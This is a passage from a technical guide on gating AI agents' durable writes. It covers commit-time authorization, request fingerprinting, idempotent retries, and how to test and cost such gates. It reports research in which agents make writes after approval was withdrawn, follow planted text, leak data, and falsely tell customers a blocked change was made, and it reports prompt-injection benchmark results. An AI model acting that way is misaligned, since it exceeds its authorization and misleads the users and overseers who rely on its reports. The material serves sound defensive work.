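Checking the approval closer to the write shortens the gap between them but doesn't eliminate it. If the gate rereads the approval at 10:20 and sends the update 50 milliseconds later, Priya could still withdraw it in between. To prevent this, the system that stores the ticket has to check the approval and write the update in one indivisible step, such as a database transaction that makes conflicting changes wait.

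The check also has to cover the approval as well as the record. Many web services support a condition called If-Match, which applies a write only if the record is still at the version the caller expects. That would stop the update after the customer's new message, but not after Priya withdrew her approval.

### One complete justification

Commit-time authorization, a rule from Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), covers all three cases. It requires that, at the moment a write takes effect, at least one complete and current justification covers that exact write. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence.

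| Evidence | What it establishes | For ticket 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone with authority has allowed this write and has not withdrawn permission | Priya's approval |
| Premise | A fact behind the approval is still true | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependency | Anything that had to happen first has happened | The warehouse has sent the replacement lamp |
| Binding | The request matches the approved one in its target, operation and content | The update marks ticket 42 "resolved", not ticket 99 |
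| Eligibility | The route by which the write arrives is still open | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

The service's policy states which of these a given write needs. A grant and a binding are always compulsory.

The evidence usually comes from several systems, and checking each kind separately can go wrong, as in an example from Santos-Grueiro. A manager gives approval 3 while a ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for the new version. The manager later revokes approval 4, but nobody revokes approval 3.

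| | Still live? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A gate with separate checks first finds a live approval, approval 3. It then finds evidence that matches version 8, the claim that came with approval 4. Both are genuine, so the gate allows the write, although no live approval covers the ticket in its current state.

The difference between the two rules lies in the order of two logical quantifiers, "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃):

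**Separate checks: ∀ kind of evidence, ∃ a justification that supplies it**

**Commit-time authorization: ∃ a justification that supplies ∀ kinds of evidence**

Each piece of evidence carries the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the gate enforces the stricter rule by rejecting evidence with mixed identifiers. The rule can also let a write through when an older approval has expired. If the manager had left approval 4 in place, the write could have gone ahead on that approval alone. Santos-Grueiro found such mixing only in cases he constructed, so it may be rare in practice, but it is easy to prevent.

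### How CommitGate applies the rule

CommitGate is his program for enforcing the rule. It sits in front of the sink, the component that makes a write durable. Here, the sink is the ticketing system.

1. The agent submits the write. It can say which approvals it is relying on, but it cannot supply the evidence itself.
2. An adapter, which the builder writes for each service, collects signed claims from the systems that own the facts.
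3. CommitGate checks the signatures, looks up the current state and compares the request with what the approval covers. It selects one complete justification or refuses the write.
4. The sink checks the authorization again in the same transaction as the write.

The last step guards against changes that happen after CommitGate's own check. In the tests, a service that did the whole check itself was just as safe. With such a service, CommitGate still adds earlier refusals, a clearer reason for each one, and selection code that several services can share.

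When one service holds the approvals and another holds the tickets, a single transaction can't cover both, so the approval service issues a single-use reservation. It permits one exact write to one version of the ticket before a set time. The ticketing system marks the reservation as used in the same transaction that updates the ticket. The drawback is that if Priya withdraws approval after the service issues the reservation, the update can still go through until the reservation expires.

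Santos-Grueiro compared this arrangement with simpler checks in 300 runs. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout while the approval changed.

| Check | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn just after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Write applied | Write applied |
| If-Match on the ticket's version | Write applied | Write applied |
| Rereading both services before the write | Write refused | Write applied |
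| CommitGate with a reservation | Write refused | Write refused |

In all of these runs, the withdrawal came before the approval service issued a reservation, so the table does not cover reservations that remain in force after their approval ends.

### Flaws in released products

Mismatches between approval and execution have occurred in products people use. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws) for Cursor, Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. The vendors have fixed the flaws in all 17.

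In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the product did, even though nothing changed between the approval and the action. One product, for example, left some of a command's arguments out of the text it showed for approval. A faster or later check would not have helped, because the fault was in what the approval covered.

In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it changed. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes one case in OpenClaw, where approval of a command that ran a script was not tied to the script's contents. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) describes another in Cursor, where an MCP server that a user had approved stayed approved after its command changed.

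The collection shows what kinds of failure occur but not how often. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro himself decided which kind of evidence each flaw had escaped.

### What agents do when an approval lapses

The gap would matter less if agents reliably noticed that an approval had lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested this by giving five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a record. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool for asking about the current status. The table counts runs in which the agent finished the task with an unauthorized write on a service that did not check whether the write was still authorized.

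| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's filter against cyber misuse refused many of the requests.

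The agent could not see some of the silent changes. But in 14 of the 36 runs, its ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change. GPT still made an unauthorized write in eight of those runs, and Sonnet in nine. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT queried it after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12. Notices worked much better, and most of Qwen's failures with a notice happened because it sent the write before the notice could arrive.

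Telling the agent about a withdrawn approval is therefore worthwhile, since it probably prevents some refused writes. It can't replace the check at commit, because an approval may lapse after the agent last looks at it. The tasks were synthetic and each ran once per condition, so readers should not expect the same exact rates in other work.

A separate test used the open-source coding agent OpenHands, running on GPT, Fable or Sonnet. The agent fixed an old bug in a Python library, tested the fix and published it through a release service. After the agent had read the approval for production, but before it published the fix, the service silently withdrew that approval. In 12 such attempts, the service checked only whether the code was up to date, and all 12 publications went through. The published code passed its tests, so a score based on working code would have counted all 12 as successes.

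The full check blocked every publication whose approval had been revoked and allowed all 12 that were still approved. When approval was silently withdrawn, the agents published to a separately approved staging environment in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. The release instructions had named staging as the fallback, so this doesn't show that agents would find an alternative unprompted. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing anything.

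The approval component in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, pauses the agent, waits for a person's answer and then runs the stored call without rereading the record or the approval. The model gets no turn between the change and the write, so even a perfectly careful model could not have caught the change. Of 25 runs with LangChain's ordinary approval step, 23 reached the point where something changed, and all 28 writes pending at that point went through without valid approval. In matching runs with CommitGate, the adapter refused all 28. The four larger models then reread the ticket every time and made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones.

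### What the check costs

CommitGate adds little delay compared with a simpler program that applies the same policy. It added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and, on average, less than a millisecond to the whole process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The added delay would likely be larger for a system that has no such check today, because the whole process includes issuing and using a reservation.

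Refusing acceptable writes is a more serious problem. In the LangChain tests, each approval was tied to the ticket's overall version, so an edit to a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval. When a model sent two approved writes for the same ticket together, the first raised the version and the gate refused the second. With 16 workers writing to one record at once, only one write in 16 succeeded.

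The remedy is to track only the facts the approval depends on. In another test, checks limited to those facts allowed all nine harmless writes that a counter for the whole service would have stopped. On the order desk, Priya's approval of an address change should lapse if someone edits the address or dispatches the parcel, but not if a colleague adds an internal note.

### What the proofs assume

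Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a gate of this kind never commits a write without a complete justification. The proof holds for a model of the system and depends on four main conditions.

- Every protected write passes through the sink.
- The sink checks and writes in one indivisible step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters to the authorization.
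- The systems that supply evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier.

The proof does not show that the Python services match the model, and it does not cover crash recovery. When reservations are used, the guarantee also depends on how closely the two services' clocks agree. The two prototypes with separate approval and ticket services did not fully meet the condition on honest evidence, so the strongest result does not apply to them.

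The condition about listing every relevant fact is probably the hardest to meet. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested a similar system, BSC-R, on 4,403 writes that had become invalid after approval. Checking only at approval let all of them through. At commit, comparing only the request let 60.5% through, comparing only the surrounding state let 39.0% through, and comparing both let none through. But on a broader set of 2,560 attacks from another research group, BSC-R allowed 25% of the invalid writes because that set included conditions it did not record.

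Shu also reports a 44.5% failure rate on the broader set for a reimplementation of CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's gate. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and sink. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the original, which no independent group appears to have tested.

### SecureClaw's preview and commit

CommitGate leaves the builder to define what "the same request" means. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) is more specific. It describes a system that computes a fingerprint of the complete request when it is approved and again when it runs. In the paper's example, an agent emails an invoice to the person who approves payments.

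1. **Propose.** The agent names the action and its inputs.
2. **Put into a fixed form.** A gateway adds the caller's identity, the session, and details such as the recipient and the invoice's version. It writes all the fields in a standard order and format, so the same request always produces the same text.
3. **Fingerprint and approve.** The gateway computes a fingerprint of that text, and a policy engine issues a signed decision for that fingerprint alone.
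4. **Verify.** The executor, the only component that can reach the email service, recomputes the fingerprint from the request it is about to run. It confirms that the decision was to allow the request, that the approval is recent, and that nobody has used it before. If the action needs a user's confirmation, that must match the same fingerprint.
5. **Commit or refuse.** The executor sends the email only if every check passes.

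The fingerprint is

**h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ))**

where ρ is the request, Canon(ρ) is its fixed form and k is a secret key. HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short code. Changing one character of the text changes the code, and nobody without the key can compute the right one. If the agent substitutes another recipient after approval, the fingerprints differ and the executor refuses.

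SecureClaw also limits what the agent can read. When a tool returns private data, the agent receives a short summary and a reference number, and the executor substitutes the real data only when it carries out the write.

Ma and Schmid compared an agent running GPT-4o-mini with and without these protections on three benchmarks of attacks.

| Test | Measure | No defence | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
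| AgentDojo, 629 attacked tasks | Attacks that succeeded | 31.5% | 0.6% |
| | User's tasks completed | 47.2% | 56.6% |
| AgentDojo, 97 tasks with no attack | User's tasks completed | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| Agent Security Bench, 2,000 attacked tasks | Attacks that succeeded | 91.7% | 0% |
| | User's tasks completed | 0.9% | 88.9% |
| AgentLeak, 496 attacked tasks | Tasks that leaked private data | 94.0% | 3.2% |

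With the protection, the agent completes 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there is no attack, down from 68. That is a moderate loss compared with CaMeL, a stricter system that stopped every AgentDojo attack but completed only 29 of those tasks. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but no attack succeeded on Agent Security Bench with four other models either.

SecureClaw's high completion rate under attack comes partly from its refusals, which include a suggestion for a safe next step, such as saving a draft. In a sample of 50 attacked tasks, these suggestions raised completion from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded.

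These benchmarks test the whole system, so they don't isolate the fingerprint's effect. A more direct test consisted of 25 attempts to cheat the executor, for example by changing the recipient after approval or reusing an old approval, and four legitimate requests. The executor refused all 25 attempts and allowed the four requests. All four attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo used actions the policy permitted, three of them with the wrong recipient or missing context. In those cases the executor carried out the approved write, but it should not have been approved.

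SecureClaw's security proof assumes that the fixed form includes every field that can change the result. If the gateway left out the currency of a payment, the fingerprint would stay the same when the currency changed. The executor might also accept a withdrawn approval, because it checks the approval's age but its listed checks don't cover withdrawal. A short time limit reduces that risk, and checking for withdrawal within the service's own transaction could remove it.

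### Retries that write twice

Suppose the payment provider refunds £28 for the lamp, but a network fault blocks its reply. Without the reply, the gate can't distinguish a completed refund from a failed one. If it tries again, the customer may be paid twice, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing.

Agents often propose a high-risk action again when the outcome of the first attempt is uncertain. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested three families of models on 10,152 such cases. The agent proposed an equivalent action in 39.8% of them. The rate was 58.0% when the confirmation was lost and 46.0% after a timeout.

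Single-use approvals do not solve this problem by themselves, because the gate may refuse the old approval token and then issue a fresh one for what looks like a new request. One decision by Priya could then authorize two refunds. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues' CapLease system keeps a permanent record of each approval, identified by the action and the person's confirmation. Equivalent requests are matched to the same record, however many tokens the agent asks for.

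The record moves through three states: issued, prepared and committed. CapLease marks it "prepared" before contacting the outside service, so two workers cannot both start the same refund. It also creates an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every retry. If the service supports such keys, a retry returns the earlier result without paying again.

In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the program at awkward moments, CapLease produced no duplicates when the service honoured the key. When the service ignored the key, duplicates occurred, because the shop's records can't show whether the provider acted before the connection failed. CapLease's steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average. An ordinary server database with the same records prevented duplicates equally well, so a shop can build this protection without adopting CapLease.

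A good key stays the same across retries of one write and differs between separate writes. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) explains that a new key for each attempt prevents the service from recognising retries, while a key shared by two different writes makes it refuse the second as a duplicate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds its key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time period. That works for quick retries, but if a new period starts between two attempts, the second gets a new key and the payment can be made twice. Two genuine refunds of the same amount in one period could also share a key. Deriving the key from the approval record avoids both problems.

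Every route to the service has to require the idempotency key. According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), one checkout protocol requires the key on its ordinary web interface but makes it optional on its MCP interface. An agent using MCP could therefore send a valid purchase without a key, and a retry could repeat the payment and the order.

### Building the check

The order desk can combine these methods in six steps. Suppose Priya approves a new delivery address for order 1182.

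1. **Fingerprint the exact request.** The gate writes every field that affects the result in a fixed form, computes the fingerprint and stores both. It later runs the stored request, not a copy the agent sends again. *AID-Guard* (2026) does the same, reloading the approved request and discarding any changes the caller has made.
2. **Record the version.** The approval includes the version of the address and dispatch details that Priya saw.
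3. **Set an expiry.** Priya's approval might last until the warehouse starts packing. A reservation between two services can be much shorter, but the builder should measure the usual delay first. In Santos-Grueiro's cloud tests, over 95% of writes to separate records finished within 100 milliseconds, while almost none did in a desktop test where 16 workers shared one process.
4. **Allow one use.** The gate marks the approval as used when it makes the write, and an equivalent request leads back to the same approval.
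5. **Recheck within the same transaction.** The database confirms the approval and the version as it changes the address.
6. **Attach a stable key.** Every retry carries the same key, which the gate derives from the approval record.

If the approvals and orders are in one PostgreSQL database, steps 4 and 5 need only two statements.

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE approvals SET state = 'used'
 WHERE id = 51 AND state = 'approved'
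   AND fingerprint = 'a91c07'
   AND expires_at > clock_timestamp();
UPDATE orders SET address = '8 Mill Lane', version = version + 1
 WHERE id = 1182 AND version = 7;
COMMIT;
```

The gate must confirm that each of the two UPDATEs changed exactly one row, and cancel the transaction if either did not. It takes both the address and the version from approval 51, so it cannot combine one approval's permission with another's version. If Priya withdraws at the same moment, the database makes one change wait for the other. Either her withdrawal comes first and the address stays the same, or the new address is already in place and she has to change it back.

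The refund needs a different order of steps because the shop's database and the payment provider cannot share a transaction. The gate checks the approval and marks it "prepared" in one transaction, sends the refund with its key, and marks the approval "committed" when the provider confirms. Withdrawing the approval after the first transaction is too late to stop the refund. If the connection fails, the gate resends the refund with the same key.

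If the provider doesn't support such keys, the gate should look for the refund in the provider's records before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls* recommends this kind of check but notes that simultaneous retries can still produce a duplicate. The gate can reduce that risk by allowing only one retry at a time for each order. A refund may take a few minutes to appear in the provider's records, so the gate should wait before checking and pass the case to staff if the result is still unclear.

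## Testing a write gate and weighing its cost

The order desk now has a gate that carries out exactly the refund Priya approved. The shop still doesn't know how many bad refunds the gate would let through, or how many good ones it would stop. It can find out by running the gate on writes that people have already judged to be good or bad.

### A test procedure

1. **Record real writes.** For a few weeks, the gate gives a verdict on every write but stops none, while staff approve writes as they did before. The shop saves each call with the conversation and the records as they stood, because Monday's refund may look wrong against Thursday's records.
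2. **Label them.** Two people separately mark each write as acceptable, excessive or harmful, without seeing the gate's verdict. An excessive write goes beyond the request but does no damage, such as an unrequested comment on a related ticket.
3. **Add bad writes.** Real traffic may contain only a handful. The shop should invent more of both kinds, including sequences such as eight £50 refunds to one customer, in which each call looks fine alone.
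4. **Give each bad write a harmless twin.** The twin is the same refund, but this time the customer has accepted it.
5. **Replay everything through the gate** on a copy of the records, and save each verdict, its reason and the time it took.
6. **Run the agent on whole tasks,** with and without the gate. A replay can't show what the agent does after a refusal.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
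| Miss rate | Bad writes allowed, divided by all bad writes |
| False-block rate | Good writes stopped, divided by all good writes |
| Valid task success | Tasks completed without an unauthorized write, divided by all tasks |
| Delay | Time from proposal to commit, including any wait for staff |
| Interruptions | Requests to a person per 1,000 writes, and the minutes they take |

People will still disagree about some labels. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged 106 possible writes by an office agent. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority matched the benchmark's answer on 72 of those. The shop should report disputed writes separately and set a rule for each kind before the next test.

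The number of bad writes in the test limits how low a miss rate it can show. If the gate stops all of 60 bad writes, its real miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 bad writes, all stopped. The shop should also set some cases aside until it has finished adjusting the gate, since a gate tuned on a set of cases will do better on those than on new ones.

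### What task success hides

An agent can finish a task and make an unauthorized write on the way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a fixed list of the writes the user had authorized. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault that also had an open ticket. Four of the 11 models also commented on the ticket. A score based only on the reply would miss the comment.

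On tasks with a clear request, 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal also contained an unauthorized write. The paper's headline figure of 12.8% also includes ambiguous tasks, on which the benchmark counted the goal as met whatever the agent did. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

The gap can be larger in other settings. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents that several people share. When it gave credit only for tasks completed without an unauthorized tool call, the scores of four agents fell by 11 to 24 percentage points.

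Valid task success avoids this problem. In *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a run counts as a success only if the agent reached the goal and no forbidden change took effect. Attempts the policy rejected don't count against the run, so the score measures the agent and its controls together. To judge the agent alone, a builder should also count the rejected attempts.

A test that measures only task success can also make a useful restriction look purely harmful, because it doesn't count the unauthorized writes the restriction prevents. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, researchers told three models to stop and ask before writing to outsiders or to a target the user had not named. The share of runs with unauthorized writes fell by 52% to 71%, while goal completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

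A gate sometimes raises task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden write can leave records in a wrong state without raising an error, so the task fails even though every call seemed to work. Yu and colleagues found that their gate significantly raised the share of airline tasks that an agent solved in two, three or four consecutive attempts. Success did not fall on tasks where the gate never intervened. Retail success fell, which they attribute to the order in which the agent made its changes.

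### What a low miss rate hides

A gate that refuses everything has a miss rate of zero. So does a gate that never produces a usable verdict, if the harness treats a missing verdict as a refusal.

A gate's log should record failures separately from refusals, because both stop an operation from running. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reviewed 80 forbidden and 80 permitted operations and had to report its findings in a fixed structure. None of the forbidden operations ran, but the model correctly refused only 22 of them and gave no usable answer for the other 58. Only 10 permitted operations ran. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, 71 permitted operations ran and still no forbidden ones did, although up to six forbidden operations got through when they repeated the test with more random output.

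A second reviewer can also block many permitted requests, which the miss rate doesn't measure. On a set of requests from public access-control examples, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests. Adding another model as a second reviewer removed that error but blocked 171 permitted requests.

Harmless twins of harmful commands expose excessive caution, as they did when Wu and colleagues tested judges that read only a command's text. Agents need a similar check, because an agent that asks about everything will make few unauthorized writes. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, models asked unnecessary questions in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs where the request was clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorized writes and asked the most unnecessary questions.

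### The Era by Eon benchmark

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models as agents on 41 business tasks, behind a gateway that lets no write take effect. Era by Eon is a product that generates an imaginary company, with its staff, customers and records, and simulates the software the company uses. The benchmark uses ten of these simulated systems, including Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support tickets and Slack for chat.

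The gateway passes reads to the systems and blocks every write. It tells the two apart by the tool's read-only annotation, the HTTP method or, for Amazon's cloud, the operation's name. In most tasks, the model receives an error message after a blocked write, saying that the environment is read-only and nothing changed. In a few tasks, it instead receives the response that the real product would give after a successful change.

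The gateway saves the full content of each blocked write, and the researchers grade it as if it had succeeded. If an agent tries to email a customer a confidential risk score, they count the attempt as a disclosure, even though the customer never receives the email.

| Kind of work | Tasks | An example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-record tickets | 5 | Telling a clinic that an allergy record is corrected after the gateway refused the correction |
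| Account health and escalation | 4 | Promising a refund that the contract does not allow |
| Claims across several systems | 5 | Confirming receipt of a file that never arrived |
| Refunds and order support | 6 | Promising a refund above the agent's authority |
| Confidential fields and planted documents | 12 | Giving a customer an internal score |
| Rebuilt incidents | 7 | Trying to purge records that company policy says to keep |
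| HR records | 2 | Confirming a dismissal that the records contradict |

Several tasks are paired with a safe version. In one task, a customer's comment on a ticket claims that the company approved a 20% credit, but staff recorded that they refused it. In the safe version, staff did approve the credit, and a model fails if it won't report the approval.

The researchers ran each model three times on every task. Of the 2,337 runs, 2,304 produced an answer, and they found a violation in 918 of those (40%). In 290 runs the model made a false claim about what it had done or what the records showed, in 266 it followed planted text, and in 249 it sent sensitive data to the wrong people. In 93 it made promises that no record supported, in 13 it acted against a stated policy, and in 7 it refused a safe twin.

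The models fall into four tiers. The differences within the top tier are too small for three runs per task to establish an order.

| Tier | Models and share of answered runs with a violation | Correct runs per model, of at most 123 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (22%), GPT-6 Astra (22%), Nova Pro (23%), Gemini 4 Argon (24%) | 30 to 88 |
| 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol (29%), Claude Opus 5 (37%), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (37%), Claude Fable 5.1 (38%) | 49 to 81 |
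| 3 | GPT-6 Sol (41%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (42%), GPT-6 Luna (43%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (45%), Grok 4.7 (46%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (48%), DeepSeek V3.2 (50%) | 47 to 60 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol (51%), Claude Sonnet 5 (51%), GPT-5.6 Luna (53%), Kimi K3 (55%) | 35 to 49 |

The last column matters because a model can have a low violation rate without doing the task. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the lowest violation rates but completed the task correctly in only 30 runs, the fewest of any model. In another 64 runs, it did nothing wrong but didn't do the task. GPT-6 Astra had about the same violation rate and 88 correct runs.

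A model's overall violation rate is also a poor guide to its performance on a particular job. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and order support, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 12. On confidential fields and planted documents, Opus had 3 in 36 runs and Astra had 12. The order desk should test models on its own kind of work.

The rates also depend on grading decisions. Code flagged suspicious runs, and one person made the final decision in most cases. The researchers added some rules after seeing a first version of the results. These rules reclassified 33 more runs as violations and raised Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%. The researchers also left unanswered runs out of the rates, which helps a model that refuses to start a difficult task.

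### Does blocking writes change the behaviour?

It almost certainly does. Many of the false claims came after the gateway refused a change and the model told a customer or colleague that the change had been made. If the write had gone through, the same message would have been true. The 40% is therefore not an estimate of how often these agents would damage a company's records, and only 13 runs were classed as actions against policy. But real gates refuse writes too, so the finding that agents sometimes misreport a refusal is useful. In 10 of the 57 runs of the allergy task, the models told the clinic that the record had been updated.

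A refusal can also hide later mistakes, because an agent that learns at its first write that the environment is read-only may give up before making them. Other agents might try riskier changes because they know the changes won't take effect. The benchmark doesn't establish which effect is larger.

The tasks with false success messages avoid the explicit warning, but Sadon and colleagues do not report them separately. A weakness of these tasks is that nothing has changed, so an agent that checks its work will find the old record and may repeat the write or report a fault.

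A better test of the effect would run the same tasks on disposable copies of the company, with writes taking effect in half the runs and failing in the other half. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the effect comes from the refusals. A builder testing a real gate needs the copies anyway, because a gateway that blocks every write can't test whether a gate separates good writes from bad ones.

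The benchmark suggests one more test case for the order desk. The gate refuses a refund, and the tester checks whether the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

### A calculation with 1,000 writes

Suppose the order desk's agent proposes 1,000 writes, of which five are harmful. That rate is invented because none has been published for a shop like this. The error rates come from published tests, but the tests used different actions and people, so the comparison is only illustrative.

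In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused an agent's proposals. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe proposals and refused 8.3% of good ones, taking a median of 16.3 seconds. Another screen quoted the user's restriction and stated the combined effect of the proposal and the steps before it. With that screen, volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe proposals and refused 14.2% of good ones, taking 33.2 seconds.

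The classifier has auto mode's published error rates, 17% misses and 0.4% false blocks. In the last option, a person uses the better screen to review top-tier writes that the classifier has allowed. The calculation assumes that the top tier contains 2% of the good writes and three of the five harmful ones, and that the person and the classifier make mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Harmful writes passed | Good writes stopped | Attention |
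|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 5.0 | 0 | None |
| A person approves everything | 2.8 | 83 | 4.5 hours |
| Classifier | 0.9 | 4 | None |
| Classifier, then a person for the top tier | 0.5 | 7 | 11 minutes |

The figures for the person approving everything probably overstate both how many good writes staff would stop and how many harmful ones they would catch. Half the proposals in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than staff would. If staff caught harmful writes at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's paid testers, about 4.3 of the five would pass.

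Fatigue could make this worse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for 25 decisions and then becomes less reliable. Sending 64% of actions to this reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. The simulation assumes this decline, so it shows a possible effect of fatigue and is not evidence of how real people behave.

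The classifier's figures depend even more on which test is used. At the rates Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous requests, it would let through 3.5 harmful writes and block 317 good ones, more of each than the person would.

### How the base rate changes the ranking

The base rate can change how the four arrangements rank by total cost, but not how they rank by harmful writes passed. Suppose each harmful write that passes costs the shop £200, each good write stopped costs £2, and an hour of attention costs £20. The top tier still contains 2% of good writes and three-fifths of harmful ones. The table gives the cost per 1,000 writes.

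| Harmful writes | No gate | Person approves everything | Classifier | Classifier and top-tier review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | **£2** | £258 | £8 | £18 |
| 1 in 2,000 | £100 | £312 | **£25** | £27 |
| 5 in 1,000 | £1,000 | £806 | £178 | **£110** |
| 50 in 1,000 | £10,000 | £5,749 | £1,708 | **£944** |

Having no gate is cheapest if fewer than about one write in 21,000 is harmful. Between that rate and about one in 1,700, the classifier alone is cheapest. Above one in 1,700, it is cheaper to add human review of the top tier. With these figures, having a person approve everything is never cheapest.

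The case for human review depends on people catching what the classifier misses. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. If the shop's staff did no better, and five in every 1,000 writes were harmful, top-tier review would bring the total cost to £182, slightly more than using the classifier alone. The shop should therefore test its reviewers on harmful writes that the classifier has allowed.

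### When a check is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single kind of write. Without a check, the expected loss per write is p × L, where p is the chance that the write is harmful and L is the loss if it is. A check catches a share c of harmful writes, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − c) × L. But the check also costs k for the review and d for the delay, and it stops a share f of good writes, each at a cost of b. Checking is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs:

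**p × c × L > k + d + (1 − p) × f × b**

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simpler version for an agent deciding whether to ask a person. The agent should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. Unlike the longer rule, this version assumes that the person always decides correctly. The difference matters because people often approve bad actions.

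Here is the rule applied to two rows of the order desk's tier table. The reviewer's rates come from Hossain and colleagues' better screen, and the other figures are invented.

| | Add an internal note | Refund above £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the write is harmful | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |
| Loss if it is | £2 | £120 |
| **Expected harm prevented** | **£0.01** | **£1.82** |
| Reviewer's time | £0.18 | £0.18 |
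| Delay | £0 | £0.50 |
| False blocks (£0.50 per note, £3 per refund) | £0.07 | £0.42 |
| **Cost of checking** | **£0.25** | **£1.10** |

A person should therefore review large refunds but not internal notes. Reviewing notes would be worth the cost only if at least about one in six were harmful, while for large refunds the threshold is about one in 82. But if reviewers caught only 13.6% of bad refunds, review would prevent £0.33 of harm per refund, less than it costs. The shop would then do better to improve the approval request or block more of these refunds in code.

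An automatic check can still be worthwhile for notes. A classifier with auto mode's error rates would prevent about 0.8p of harm per note and cause about 0.2p of harm through false blocks, so it would be worth using if each check cost less than about 0.6p. Delay is rarely an obstacle for checks in code, since even CommitGate's check at commit adds less than a millisecond on average.

The rule treats each write separately, but one mistake can lead to others. If the agent relies on a false note when it answers later messages, L should include those later errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the expected harm per unreviewed action rise as the agent does more without review. In one of its examples, the harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, yet the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

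The rule is least reliable for rare disasters, because nobody can estimate p well. If the agent has proposed 300 customer deletions and none was wrong, the true error rate could still be 1 in 100. For a loss the shop could not absorb, switching the tool off is safer than relying on such an estimate.

### Adjusting the gate after release

Each week someone should read the gate's refusals and sort the mistaken ones by cause. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) sorts 22 runs with false alarms this way. In 15, the user had authorized a recipient only in ordinary text, which the system's list of allowed recipients did not use. The other seven came from ambiguous policies. The order desk would give the gate a way to record such permission and have a manager decide what an ambiguous policy means, because making the whole gate more lenient would not properly fix either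 problem.

Reviewing refusals won't reveal harmful writes that the gate allowed, so staff should also check a random sample of allowed writes. A count of refusals doesn't prove that a gate works. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier denied an action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, and calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work, but some of those denials may have stopped harmless actions.

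Repeated overrides need investigation. If staff overrule the same refusal 20 times in a month, the rule may be too strict, or the staff may have stopped reading the refusals. Someone who did not make those decisions should label a sample of the refused writes before the shop changes the rule.

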